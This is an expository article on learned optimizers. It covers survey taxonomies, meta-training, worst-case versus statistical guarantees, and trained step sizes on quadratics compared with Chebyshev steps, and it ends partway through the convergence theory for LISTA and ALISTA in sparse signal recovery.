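# Learned optimizers: what the surveys cover, where they beat hand-designed methods, and what can be proved about them

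## What learning to optimize is and what its surveys cover

Learning to optimize means training an optimization method on sample problems instead of deriving it from theory. An optimization problem asks for the input x that makes some function f(x) as small as possible. The function might measure how badly a neural network classifies photographs, where x is the network's weights, or how poorly a reconstructed medical scan fits the scanner's measurements. Few such problems have a solution that can be written as a formula, so a computer starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The method that produces the steps is called the optimizer, and the problem or network it is applied to is called the optimizee.

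Most optimizers rely on the gradient, the list of slopes of f at the current point, one for each coordinate of x. The gradient points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so the simplest method, gradient descent, moves the opposite way:

x(t+1) = x(t) − α ∇f(x(t))

Here x(t) is the guess after t steps, ∇f(x(t)) is the gradient at that guess, and α is the step size. A step size that is too small makes progress slow, and one that is too large overshoots and can move the guesses further and further from the solution. The convergence rate describes how fast the error shrinks. Under linear convergence, for instance, each step multiplies the error by at most a fixed factor below one. With a factor of 0.8, at most about 11% of the error remains after ten steps.

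Gradient descent and Adam are hand-designed optimizers. Adam, a standard method for neural networks, adapts the step size of each coordinate using running averages of past gradients. Hand-designed methods usually fit in a few lines and often come with a theorem about the class of functions on which they work. To build a learned optimizer, researchers write an update rule with adjustable parts, run it on many sample problems, and use a training procedure to change those parts until the rule performs well.

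Training an optimizer may help because many applications solve nearly identical problems repeatedly. *Learning to optimize* (Chen, Liu and Yin, 2024) places these applications between two extremes. Someone with a single problem should solve it once and store the answer, while someone who must handle every problem in a broad class should use the classical algorithm with the best guarantee. The applications in between involve related problems that share real structure, but that structure is often too vague to express mathematically. A trained model may be able to exploit it even when an analyst cannot.

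### The update rule and meta-training

The survey from which most later work takes its vocabulary is by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Optimize*. They write a learned optimizer in one general form:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g(z(t), φ)

Here z(t) is the information available at step t, such as the points visited so far and the gradients there. The function g turns that information into a step, and φ contains the adjustable parameters of g, which may be a single number or all the weights of a neural network. Gradient descent is the special case in which g multiplies the latest gradient by α, and α is the only parameter in φ.

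Meta-training is the process that fits φ. It needs a task distribution, the probability distribution from which the sample optimizees come, and it looks for the φ that minimizes

E[ w(1) f(x(1)) + w(2) f(x(2)) + … + w(T) f(x(T)) ]

E is the average over functions f drawn from the task distribution. T is the unroll length, the number of optimizer steps that meta-training simulates on one problem, and the weight w(t) sets how much the loss after step t counts. φ affects the sum only through the x(t), all of which it determines. The usual procedure is to run the optimizer for T steps, use backpropagation to compute how the sum would change with φ, adjust φ slightly, and repeat on new problems.

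The designer chooses the weights and the unroll length. Putting all the weight on the last step rewards only the final result, which suits an application with a fixed number of steps. Spreading the weight across steps also rewards early progress. A long unroll takes a lot of memory, and its training gradients tend to explode or vanish. A short unroll can favour an update rule that does well for twenty steps but badly over thousands. Chen and colleagues describe this trade-off as a dilemma that recurrent designs had not resolved.

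When the solutions of the sample problems are known, training can instead penalize the distance between the optimizer's output and the solution. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) calls this a regression loss and calls a loss built from f itself an objective loss. Amos notes that objective losses work better when a problem has several solutions.

"Amortized" means that the computation spent on training is spread over many later solves, each of which needs little computation. In Amos's example, from a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns to compress and regenerate images), a trained model solved a batch of 1,024 inner problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. This example is close to a best case, because the autoencoder needs these solutions at every training iteration and tolerates rough ones early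 on. In other applications, Amos says, training the model often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have, and learned methods typically cannot match the accuracy of standard solvers.

### Model-free and model-based designs

Chen and colleagues sort learned optimizers by the form of g before training. A model-free design is a general network with no known algorithm as its template. Most, including the LSTM optimizers for training neural networks, use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a policy proposes each step and receives the resulting drop in loss as its reward. There are also searched formulas, which are update rules that a trained controller assembles from parts such as the gradient, its running average, square roots and ordinary arithmetic. People can read the resulting rule,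 and the best one also worked on image classification and on Google's translation system.

A model-based design adds learned parts to a known algorithm. Algorithm unrolling turns each of a fixed number of iterations into a layer of a network. Step sizes, thresholds or matrices that are normally set from theory become trainable parameters, and all the layers are trained together. Plug-and-play methods replace one sub-step of an algorithm with a network already trained for another purpose. For example, many image-reconstruction algorithms alternate between fitting the measurements and a step that in effect removes noise, so a neural denoiser can replace the second step. Because the denoiser was trained separately from the surrounding algorithm, it can be reused in a different one, which is usually not possible for a component trained end to end.

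Unrolled networks also differ in their goal. Some are meant to minimize a stated objective faster. Others are meant to recover a true signal, and for them the objective is only a proxy. For example, the objective may be based on exact sparsity, but real images are not exactly sparse. A network trained on true signals can therefore return a better image than the objective's exact minimizer, and its advantage over a classical solver is then not only speed.

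The line between the two families is blurry, since a recurrent network can be used just to choose step sizes for a classical algorithm. Still, building in a classical algorithm's structure can help a great deal. Chen and colleagues tested both families on the Lasso, a least-squares problem with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. At the smaller of two problem sizes, 16-layer unrolled networks reached a precision that took FISTA, an accelerated hand-designed method and the strongest baseline in the test, hundreds of iterations. Two of the three LSTM optimizers failed to lower the objective at all. But the unrolled networks had the structure of the Lasso built in, and the problems had only 10 or 50 unknowns because the LSTM designs took too much memory for anything larger. Neural-network training offers much less structure to build in. The only learned optimizers the benchmark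 tested on it were model-free, and whether they beat hand-designed methods depended on the network being trained and the length of the run.

### How other surveys divide the field

In *Algorithm Unrolling*, Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) cover only the unrolling branch and organize it by application, from medical imaging to speech processing. They argue that an unrolled network has far fewer parameters than a generic one, so it needs less training data and tends to generalize better, and that each layer still corresponds to a recognizable step of an algorithm.

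Signal-processing researchers also call the technique deep unfolding. *Deep Unfolding*, a review by Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), sorts the methods by how much of the original algorithm they replace with learned parts. Those that replace the least learn only settings such as the step size of each iteration. Others go further and learn the parameters of the objective, so that each layer may in effect solve a slightly different problem. A third group adds a learned correction to the classical update, and a fourth replaces the computations inside an iteration with small neural networks, keeping little more than the flow of information between iterations. A design with learned step sizes can run on problems of another dimension without retraining, but it depends on the objective being right. Neural replacements tolerate a wrong objective but generally need retraining when the data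 change.

Amos classifies models by whether they evaluate the objective f when solving a new problem. A fully amortized model maps a description of the problem straight to a predicted solution without computing f. A semi-amortized model computes f, usually over several iterations, so an optimizer that uses gradients in the update above is semi-amortized. Amos finds that the most successful semi-amortized methods learn only the starting point or a few components of the update, while free-form sequence models can be unstable and overfit badly. This is consistent with the benchmark result on templates.

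*Learn to optimize* (Tang and Yao, 2024), an overview in *National Science Review*, uses the name most broadly. It includes the choice and tuning of existing solvers, a line of work that goes back to the 1970s and deals largely with discrete problems such as planning the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It groups methods by what training produces: a model that predicts how well a solver will do on a given problem, a single solver, or a portfolio of several. A learned update rule counts as a single solver. A separate survey, *Toward Automated Algorithm Design* (2024), covers meta-black-box optimization, which deals with problems where the optimizer receives function values but no gradients.

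### Worst-case and statistical guarantees

Theorems about hand-designed optimizers usually give a worst-case guarantee, a bound that holds for every problem in a stated class. Meta-training aims at something else, good average performance over a task distribution. A family of one-variable problems that Ochs and Sucker, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms*, use as a running example makes the difference easy to compute. Each problem has the form

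f(x) = (p/2)x² − x

where p is a positive number that sets the curvature, and the solution is x = 1/p. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the error by 1 − αp.

Suppose p can lie anywhere between 1 and 9. The step size with the best worst-case guarantee is 0.2, which shrinks the error to at most 0.8 of its previous size at each step, whatever p is. Now suppose that the problems that come up in practice all have p between 1 and 1.5. Meta-training on them would settle near a step size of 0.8, which shrinks the error to at most 0.2 of its previous size. After ten steps at p = 1, the worst-case step size leaves 11% of the error and the learned one leaves about a ten-millionth. On a problem with p = 9, however, the learned step size makes the error 6.2 times larger at each step, and about 84 million times larger after ten steps.

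The first problems are in-distribution, meaning they come from the task distribution used in meta-training, and the last is out-of-distribution. The arithmetic also explains how a learned optimizer can be faster than methods that theorists call optimal, such as Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent. These methods are optimal in the sense that no method has an essentially better bound over the whole class of problems, but another method can still be faster on part of that class.

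A statistical guarantee bounds the average loss or failure rate over a distribution of problems, and it holds with a stated probability over the sample of training problems. Ochs and Sucker treat each run as a random trajectory, so the number of steps to a solution, or the factor by which the error shrinks, has a mean, a median and quantiles. Such a bound allows rare, severe failures, and it no longer holds when the problems come from a different distribution. That change may be hard to detect because, as Tang and Yao point out, it is not clear for many discrete problems how to measure the similarity of two instances.

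*Learning Acceleration Algorithms for Fast Parametric Convex Optimization with Certified Robustness* (2025) distinguishes worst-case bounds after a finite number of steps from asymptotic convergence, which means that an optimizer reaches a solution in the limit. A theorem about the limit guarantees nothing about the result after twenty steps, even if it covers every problem in the class.

*Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) distinguishes two ways to obtain guarantees. One imposes structural constraints that force convergence. The other tries to certify the learned algorithm, either by adding worst-case rates to the training objective or by using statistical bounds. The literature review in *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026) describes the constraints as limits on what the learned part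 may predict. Such limits may exclude some very fast updates along with those that could prevent convergence.

### Four theoretical questions

Chen and colleagues organized the theory, mainly that of model-based designs, around four questions. The first, capacity, is whether any parameters let a learned optimizer provably beat classical algorithms on its task distribution. It also covers whether a safeguard can keep the optimizer from doing worse on other tasks. A safeguard replaces a learned update with a hand-designed one when the learned update fails a check. The second question, trainability, is whether training will find those parameters. The third, generalization, is how well the optimizer performs on unseen problems, both those from the same source and harder ones. The fourth, interpretability, is what the optimizer has learned.

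"Learning to Optimize: A Primer and a Benchmark" (2021) described capacity and interpretability as partly solved, and only for problems related to signal and image processing. For example, theorems on recovering sparse signals showed that suitable parameters give a better convergence rate than that of the classical algorithms. Generalization bounds existed for a few specific models and held for new problems from the training distribution. There was almost no theory of trainability, except mainly for work on tuning step sizes for quadratic problems, and almost no theory of any kind for model-free designs.

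That verdict is now out of date, though parts of it still hold. Shlezinger and colleagues review later results, including a generalization bound for unrolled sparse-recovery networks. The bound limits the gap between training loss and expected loss to a constant times √(P log K / N), where P is the number of trainable parameters, K the number of layers and N the number of training samples. Adding layers therefore raises the bound only slightly unless it also adds parameters, while halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

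One analysis of trainability proves that gradient descent can reach zero training loss if the network has more parameters than there are samples, is wide enough, and starts from suitable random weights. This result covers only the training set. A stronger theorem covers new problems but assumes that the coordinates of the signal are statistically independent. At the end of 2025, Shlezinger and colleagues still called training guarantees "relatively scarce". They also caution that the capacity theorems prove only that parameters that give fast convergence exist, not that standard training will find them. The parameters in a theorem about a learned optimizer's speed may therefore differ from those that training produced for the experiments.

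## Step sizes learned for quadratic problems

The simplest learned optimizer is gradient descent with trained step sizes. On a quadratic function a few multiplications give its exact result, so both its gains and its failures are easy to see. A quadratic in many unknowns has the form

f(x) = ½ (x − x*)ᵀ H (x − x*)

where x* is the solution and the matrix H describes how the function curves. H has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the problem splits into separate one-variable problems. As in the earlier one-variable example, a gradient step of size α multiplies the error along each direction by (1 − αh), where h is the curvature there. Two steps of sizes α(1) and α(2) multiply the error by

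(1 − α(1)h)(1 − α(2)h)

All directions share the same step sizes, so a schedule of T steps defines a polynomial of degree T in h. The polynomial always equals 1 at h = 0, and a good schedule makes it small at the curvatures that occur.

### An exact solution in two steps

Suppose every training problem has only the curvatures 1 and 100, though the problems may differ in their solutions and starting points. If meta-training minimizes the loss after two steps, a step of 0.01 followed by a step of 1 is optimal. The first step removes all the error at curvature 100, since 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0, and leaves 99% of the error at curvature 1. The second step removes the rest. A step of 1 would make any error at curvature 100 grow 99-fold, but the first step has already removed that error.

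Someone who knows only that the curvatures lie between 1 and 100 has to keep the polynomial small over the whole range. The best schedule for that purpose consists of Chebyshev steps, named after a family of polynomials. For T steps and curvatures from μ to L, Takabe and Wadayama (2020), in *Convergence Acceleration via Chebyshev Step*, give them as

α(t) = 1 / [ (L + μ)/2 + ((L − μ)/2) cos((2t − 1)π / 2T) ], for t = 1, …, T

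The table shows how much of the error three two-step schedules leave, as a multiple of the starting error.

| Schedule | Curvature 1 | Curvature 50 | Curvature 100 | Worst case from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned: 0.01, then 1 | 0 | 24.5 | 0 | 24.5 |
| Chebyshev: 0.0117 and 0.0645 | 0.925 | 0.924 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Best constant step: 0.0198 twice | 0.961 | 0.0001 | 0.961 | 0.961 |

In the worst case, the Chebyshev steps leave 9801/10601 of the error, about 92%. They leave that much on the training problems, which the learned pair solves completely. But at curvature 50 the learned pair makes the error 24.5 times larger, and after a second pass the error is about 600 times its original size. The learned pair increases the error at every curvature between about 2.02 and 98.98. The guarantee for the Chebyshev steps covers all of these problems.

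### Why the lower bounds still hold

No schedule can improve on the Chebyshev guarantee over the whole class. *Acceleration Methods* (2021) presents the theorem, due to Nemirovsky. For any number of steps N, and any dimension of at least N + 1, there is a quadratic with curvatures between μ and L that is hard for every method whose moves are combinations of the gradients seen so far. Each such method leaves at least this share of the error:

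2 / (ξᴺ + ξ⁻ᴺ), with ξ = (√(L/μ) + 1) / (√(L/μ) − 1)

For two steps and curvatures from 1 to 100, the formula again gives 9801/10601. The learned pair is a method of this kind, yet it leaves no error on its training problems. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a hard problem exists. One such problem has curvatures 1, 50.5 and 100, with about 95%, 4% and 1% of the squared starting error along them. A polynomial of degree two can be zero at two of these curvatures but not at all three. The training problems have only two curvatures, so none of them is this hard problem.

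The same reasoning applies to Nesterov's method, whose guarantee covers all smooth functions with curvature between μ and L everywhere. This wider class includes the hard quadratics, so the lower bound applies there too. For curvatures from 1 to 100, the Chebyshev schedule needs 27 steps to guarantee that at most 1% of the error remains, and the best constant step needs 231.

The conjugate gradient method, a hand-designed algorithm that computes its steps from the problem's gradients, also solves the training problems exactly in two steps. It requires neither training nor the values of μ and L, and it would also work at curvature 50, where the learned pair fails. *Acceleration Methods* describes it as the best first-order method on every individual quadratic, but its guarantees do not readily extend to other functions. Learned step sizes for exact quadratics are therefore mainly useful as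 a model of what happens on other problems.

People who know of a gap between curvatures can also exploit it without training. In *Super-Acceleration with Cyclical Step-sizes*, Goujaud, Scieur and colleagues (2021) studied quadratics whose curvatures lie in two intervals of equal width. They derived a version of the heavy-ball method that alternates between two step sizes. Heavy ball adds a multiple of the previous move to each gradient step. When L is much larger than μ, the alternating version needs about √(1 − R²) times as many steps as ordinary heavy ball, where R is the gap as a fraction of the whole range of curvatures. For a quadratic built from images of handwritten digits, R was 0.77, which predicts about 36% fewer steps. When the intervals shrink to the points 1 and 100, the formulas give zero momentum and step sizes of 1 and 0.01, the same as the learned pair. However, users cannot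 always estimate the gap, and beyond quadratics the guarantee holds only near a solution.

In *Average-Case Acceleration Through Spectral Density Estimation*, Pedregosa and Scieur (2020) derived the methods with the lowest average error for several cases in which the whole distribution of curvatures is known. *Universal Average-Case Optimality of Polyak Momentum* (2020) explains that each distribution has its own optimal method because the expected error is an integral over the curvatures, weighted by how common they are. Meta-training has a similar goal, but is for cases where only sample problems are available, not a formula for the distribution.

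### What no-free-lunch theorems add

No-free-lunch theorems concern a much larger set of problems. The version for search covers algorithms that look for low values of an unknown function by evaluating it at one new point after another. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that all such algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible function is equally likely. An algorithm that moves toward higher values would then find low values just as well as one that moves toward lower values.

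That average has little to do with the factor of 24.5. Within a restricted class such as quadratics with curvatures from 1 to 100, one method can beat another on every problem. A constant step of 0.01 leaves less error than a step of 0.001 at every curvature in the range. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) stresses that the proofs need strong assumptions that problems lack structure, such as a uniform distribution. Fewer than one in a million bit strings drawn uniformly can be compressed by 21 bits or more. Almost every function in the average therefore has no description much shorter than a full list of its values, whereas H and x* describe a quadratic completely.

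Wolpert agrees that real problems need not follow a uniform distribution, but argues that this alone does not justify any particular algorithm. Performance depends on how well the algorithm matches the distribution of problems it is used on. Wolpert also considers recording how algorithms perform on sample problems and training a model on the results, which is close to meta-training. A formal guarantee would still need an assumption that connects the samples to future problems. For the learned pair, this assumption is that future problems will also have curvatures very close to 1 and 100. Training on more problems with those two curvatures would give no information about how the pair performs at a curvature of 50.

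### What training finds when curvatures fill an interval

The learned pair gains so much because no curvatures lie between 1 and 100. Takabe and Wadayama trained step sizes on problems without such a gap. They built H from random matrices with 300 columns, so that the curvatures filled the range from about 1 to 9, and training minimized the distance from the solution after the last step. The trained step sizes were close to the Chebyshev steps, especially the smaller ones, and five runs with different matrices gave similar step sizes.

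The learned sequence zigzags between large and small steps, which had puzzled researchers. The order of the steps does not affect the final error on a quadratic. Takabe and Wadayama's experiments suggest that the order depends on the initial step sizes and on their training procedure, in which they trained a short schedule first and then added one step at a time. Arranging Chebyshev steps by imitating this procedure reproduced the zigzag.

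The two schedules differ because training minimizes a loss averaged over all curvatures, while Chebyshev steps minimize the worst case. Training therefore reduced the error at common curvatures and left more at rare ones. After six steps, the largest share of the error left at any curvature was 0.262 with the best constant step, 0.074 with the learned steps and 0.029 with Chebyshev steps. *Theoretical Interpretation of Learned Step Size in Deep-Unfolded Gradient Descent* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proves that training lowers the worst factor along with the average loss. With 15 trained steps, the learned schedule was slightly ahead at step 15, but Chebyshev steps did better on longer runs, where both schedules were repeated. On these problems, then, the Chebyshev formula does at least about as well as training, and it needs only μ and L.

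### Whether training finds good step sizes

*Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) studies whether meta-training can find a good step size in the simplest case, a single quadratic with the same step size α used for all t steps. The loss after t steps is a convex function of α with one minimum, so meta-training cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum. Training is still difficult because the meta-gradient, the slope of this loss with respect to α, is exponentially small in t when α is below 2/L and exponentially large when α is above it.

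For a quadratic with curvatures 1 and 9, a run of 80 steps, and a starting error of length one divided equally between the two directions, the best step size α is close to 0.2. At α = 0.1 the slope is about −0.000002, so an ordinary training update hardly changes α. At α = 0.3 the slope is about 10⁴⁰, which is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

Wang and colleagues propose minimizing the logarithm of the loss, divided by t. In the example, the two slopes become −2.2 and 10.6. They prove that gradient descent on this objective converges to the best step size if the training updates shrink at a suitable rate. Ordinary backpropagation can still fail because it computes the moderate slope as a ratio of two exponentially large or small numbers. In a test on a 20-dimensional quadratic with 80 steps, training converged within 300 updates when they rearranged the formula to cancel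 the factor common to both numbers before dividing. With TensorFlow's automatic differentiation, the step size in many settings stayed at its initial value because the computed meta-gradient was not a valid number.

Exploding and vanishing meta-gradients also affect much larger learned optimizers. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) gives them as the reason researchers have turned from backpropagation to evolution strategies. These methods change the optimizer's parameters slightly in a random direction and its opposite, run both versions and compare the losses.

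A separate step size for each iteration creates another difficulty, because the loss is no longer convex. In the two-curvature example, steps of 0.01 and then 1 eliminate the error, and so do the same steps in reverse order. Averaging the two schedules gives two steps of 0.505, which multiply the error at curvature 100 by about 2,450. The loss therefore has separate minima with very high values between them.

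*A Nonstochastic Control Approach to Optimization* (Chen and Hazan, 2023) avoids nonconvex training by treating the choice of update as a control problem and relaxing it to a convex one. The method solves N problems in sequence, taking T steps on each. For convex quadratics, its total loss exceeds that of the best fixed method in a comparison class by at most √(NT), up to constants and logarithms, so the average excess per step tends to zero. For other smooth convex functions, the bound is about (NT)^(3/4). Neither result assumes that the problems come from a fixed distribution. The comparison class includes versions of gradient descent, momentum and preconditioning, which rescales the gradient by a matrix. But the comparison uses delayed gradients that come partly from the learner's own path, so it differs from running each of those methods separately.

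### Which loss to train on

When the optimizee is a machine-learning model, minimizing its training loss may be the wrong goal. Wang and colleagues also studied linear regression with d unknown coefficients and n noisy data points. Meta-training can score a step size by how well the resulting model fits its training data or separate validation data.

When n is between a quarter and three quarters of d and the noise is strong, judging by the same data selects a step size that does not shrink as the run gets longer. The optimizer then fits the data almost perfectly, noise included, and on new problems the squared error in the coefficients is at least a constant times the noise variance. In the same setting, judging by validation data selects a step size proportional to 1/t, which keeps the total movement small. A short movement gains more than it loses because the useful signal grows in proportion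 to the total movement, while the fitted noise grows with its square. The resulting error is lower, by a constant amount, than if all coefficients were left at zero. When n is much larger than d, judging by the same data comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimal error, so separate validation data are unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with a neural-network optimizer that trained classifiers of handwritten digits. With 1,000 images and 20% label noise, meta-training on validation data gave clearly better test accuracy. With the full data set and clean labels, the difference was not significant.

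A loss based on known solutions can work badly on functions with several minima. *Deep-Unfolded Coordination* (2026) gives a one-variable example with a local minimum near −0.49 and the global minimum near 1.10. Ten gradient steps with small step sizes end at the local minimum. A loss that penalizes distance from the global minimum therefore favors steps large enough to jump into the global minimum's valley, and training can then drive the step sizes to degenerate values.

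### Proofs that cover trained networks

Song, Lin and Xu (2025), in *Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent*, prove that training succeeds for a more flexible update. At each step, a neural network reads the current value and gradient of every coordinate and outputs a multiplier between 0 and 2 for that coordinate's step size. The multiplier applies to a standard step of 1/β, where β is an upper bound on the curvature. The last layer of the network starts at zero, which makes every multiplier exactly 1, so the untrained optimizer is plain gradient descent. Its loss after T steps is at most (β/T)‖x(0) − x*‖². The theorem guarantees that each training update multiplies the training loss by at most a fixed factor r below one, which gives the following bound after k updates:

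loss after T steps ≤ rᵏ (β/T) ‖x(0) − x*‖²

The proof covers least-squares problems with more unknowns than equations and no redundant equations, so a loss of zero is always attainable. One layer of the network must have a width on the order of Nd, where N is the number of training problems and d is the number of unknowns in each. The random weights in the other layers must start at a scale that grows with T, and the largest permitted training update shrinks as T and the network's depth increase.

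Song and colleagues tested the method on ten problems, each with 512 unknowns and 400 equations, using 100 optimizer steps and a layer 5,120 units wide. They report final objectives up to 50% better than gradient descent's. Two earlier unrolled designs trained poorly at low learning rates and became unstable at high ones. The theorem compares the method with gradient descent using the fixed step 1/β, a weaker baseline than Chebyshev steps or conjugate gradients. The theorem also bounds the loss only on the training problems, not on new ones.

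In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) prove more about the result of training, but in a narrower setting. They study a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, that takes the data of a linear regression problem and predicts a new value. The network applies the same layer several times, and with suitable weights each pass performs a gradient step rescaled by a trainable matrix. Within the restricted set of weights they consider, the best ones perform these steps with a matrix close to the inverse of the data's covariance, which makes the curvatures nearly equal.

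The proof that training gets close to these weights assumes Gaussian data with identity covariance, a loss averaged over infinitely many problems, and infinitesimal training updates. The theorem about the best weights requires very large data sets, with about 655 million data points in each regression problem for ten unknowns and two passes. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the resulting loss bound is worse than the loss that a single gradient step can achieve. It also proves that two or more passes do better than one, and that a number of passes proportional to log d is enough for a very small loss.

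## LISTA and ALISTA for recovering sparse signals

On exact quadratics, learned step sizes compete with hand-designed methods that do as well without training. Learned optimizers have gained more on sparse recovery, the task of reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns. The model is

b = A x* + ε

where x* is the true signal, A is the measurement matrix, b contains the measurements and ε is noise. With 250 measurements of 500 unknowns, infinitely many signals fit b equally well. Recovery becomes possible when x* is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The positions of its non-zero entries are its support, and s is their number.

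The usual hand-designed approach is to minimize the Lasso objective:

F(x) = ½‖b − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁

The first term measures how badly x fits the measurements. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x, and a larger λ gives a solution with more zeros.

### From an ISTA step to a LISTA layer

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, handles the two terms separately. It first takes a gradient step on the least-squares term, with step size 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA:

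v = x(k) + (1/L) Aᵀ(b − A x(k))

The penalty has no slope at zero, so ISTA treats it exactly. It replaces the least-squares term with an upper bound of curvature L centred on v. Each coordinate then becomes a separate problem, to find the z that minimizes

(L/2)(z − v)² + λ|z|

If the minimizer is positive, setting the slope to zero gives z = v − λ/L, which requires v to be larger than λ/L. The negative case is the mirror image, and for every v in between the minimizer is zero. This rule is soft-thresholding, here with threshold θ = λ/L:

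η_θ(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − θ, 0)

With θ = 0.3, soft thresholding turns 1.0 into 0.7, −0.5 into −0.2, and 0.2 into 0. FISTA adds momentum to ISTA's steps. In general, the gap between the current objective value and the lowest one shrinks like 1/k after k steps of ISTA and like 1/k² with FISTA, both slower than linear convergence.

Collecting the terms in b and in x(k) gives a single formula for the ISTA step:

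x(k+1) = η_θ(W₁ b + W₂ x(k)), with W₁ = Aᵀ/L and W₂ = I − AᵀA/L

This is also the form of a neural-network layer, which multiplies its inputs by matrices and applies a simple nonlinear function. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) fixed the number of steps and trained W₁, W₂ and the thresholds by backpropagation. They named the result LISTA, for learned ISTA. All its layers shared the same matrices, and the training targets were Lasso solutions computed by a conventional solver.

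Gregor and LeCun tested LISTA on image patches of 10 × 10 pixels. One LISTA iteration came as close to the Lasso solution as 18 iterations of FISTA when the signal had 100 entries, and 35 when it had 400. These counts overstate the saving in computation. With 400 entries, multiplying by a full W₂ takes 160,000 multiplications, while FISTA's products with A and Aᵀ take 80,000 together. Gregor and LeCun also fixed about 80% of the entries of W₂ at zero, which raised the error from about 1.6 to about 2.0.

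Gregor and LeCun attributed the gain to the network having to work only for inputs from the training distribution. They also warned that running it for more steps than it was trained for might not lead to the true Lasso solution.

### From six million parameters to 32

Later versions of LISTA gave every layer its own matrices and often trained on known true signals. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, proved that much of this freedom is unnecessary. Suppose that, without noise, the outputs of deeper and deeper layers converge to x* uniformly over all bounded signals with at most s non-zero entries, and that the matrices W₂ stay bounded. A very deep layer must then leave x* almost unchanged. On the support, this means that

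x* ≈ W₂ x* + W₁ A x* − θ sign(x*)

Replacing x* by 2x* doubles every term except the last, so θ must tend to zero. The remaining terms can balance for all sparse signals only if W₂ approaches I − W₁A. Imposing this relation on every layer gives LISTA-CP, where CP stands for the coupling of the two matrices:

x(k+1) = η_θ(k)( x(k) + W(k)ᵀ(b − A x(k)) )

In their simulations, LISTA-CP matched LISTA's final accuracy, and its inner layers were more accurate. A second change addressed the way soft-thresholding shrinks correct entries toward zero along with wrong ones. In LISTA-CPSS, the largest entries, up to a set percentage of the total, pass through each layer without shrinking. The researchers tuned this percentage by hand. For signals with about 10% non-zero entries, it rose by 1.2 percentage points per layer, up to 13%.

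Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, then removed the matrices from training. They first used one matrix W for all layers, multiplied by a trained scalar γ(k) in each, and called this design TiLISTA. In ALISTA, short for analytic LISTA, they computed W from A alone. It minimizes the sum of the squared entries of WᵀA, subject to every diagonal entry being 1. This is a convex problem that requires no sample signals. Training then fits two scalars per layer, γ(k) and θ(k):

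x(k+1) = η_θ(k)( x(k) − γ(k) Wᵀ(A x(k) − b) )

The table gives the number of trainable parameters for 16 layers, 250 measurements and 500 unknowns. The counts for LISTA and TiLISTA come from formulas in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024), which also derives statistical bounds for such networks.

| Design | What training fits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
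| LISTA with separate layers | Two matrices and a threshold per layer | 6,000,016 |
| LISTA-CP, LISTA-CPSS | One matrix and a threshold per layer | 2,000,016 |
| TiLISTA | One shared matrix, two scalars per layer | 125,032 |
| ALISTA | Two scalars per layer | 32 |

Training took about 1.5 hours for LISTA-CPSS and 6 minutes for ALISTA on the same graphics card. ALISTA also had the lowest final error in the noiseless test. Finding W can itself take a lot of computation when A represents convolutions, as in many image models. For a 100 × 100 image and 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, WᵀA would have about 5 × 10¹¹ entries. Liu and colleagues proved that the solution of a much smaller problem, on a 13 × 13 grid with wrap-around edges, approximates the right filters increasingly well as the image grows.

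HyperLISTA, from *Hyperparameter Tuning is All You Need for LISTA* (2021), adds momentum to ALISTA and leaves only a few hyperparameters to tune. However, *Compressed BC-LISTA via Low-Rank Convolutional Decomposition* (2026) describes ALISTA as less flexible and possibly less accurate because it trains so few parameters. ALISTA also applies the same step sizes and thresholds to every signal, although the best values differ between signals. *Neurally Augmented ALISTA* (Behrens, Sauder and Jung, 2020) therefore uses a small recurrent network to choose them for each signal during reconstruction. This method's advantage over existing algorithms grew as the number of measurements fell relative to the number of unknowns.

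### Why the error can shrink linearly

The convergence theorems depend on how much the entries of a signal interfere with one another. Without noise, the first layer of LISTA-CP computes Wᵀb = WᵀA x*. If the diagonal entries of WᵀA are 1, coordinate i of this vector is the true value x*ᵢ plus a sum of the other non-zero entries of x*, weighted by off-diagonal entries of WᵀA. The generalized mutual coherence μ̃ is the minimum, over all such W, of the largest absolute value among these off-diagonal entries.

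Suppose μ̃ = 0.1 and x* has three entries equal to 1, with the others zero. Outside the support, the interference is at most 0.3, so a threshold of 0.3 removes all of it. On the support, each entry receives at most 0.2 of interference from the other two and loses at most 0.3 to the threshold, so its error is at most 0.5. The total error therefore falls from 3 to at most 1.5. The next layer can use a threshold of 0.15, which halves the bound on the error again. After 16 layers, the error is at most about 0.00005.

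The theorem of Chen and colleagues makes this argument general. It assumes the following:

- The measurement matrix A is known and fixed, and its columns have length 1.
- The signal has at most s non-zero entries, where s is at least 2, and none exceeds B in absolute value.
- The absolute values of the noise add up to at most σ.
- The signal is sparse enough that s < (1 + 1/μ̃)/2.
- The network starts from x(0) = 0.

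Under these assumptions, there are matrices and thresholds for LISTA-CP such that, for every permitted signal and noise,

‖x(k) − x*‖ ≤ sB · rᵏ + Cσ, with r = μ̃(2s − 1) < 1

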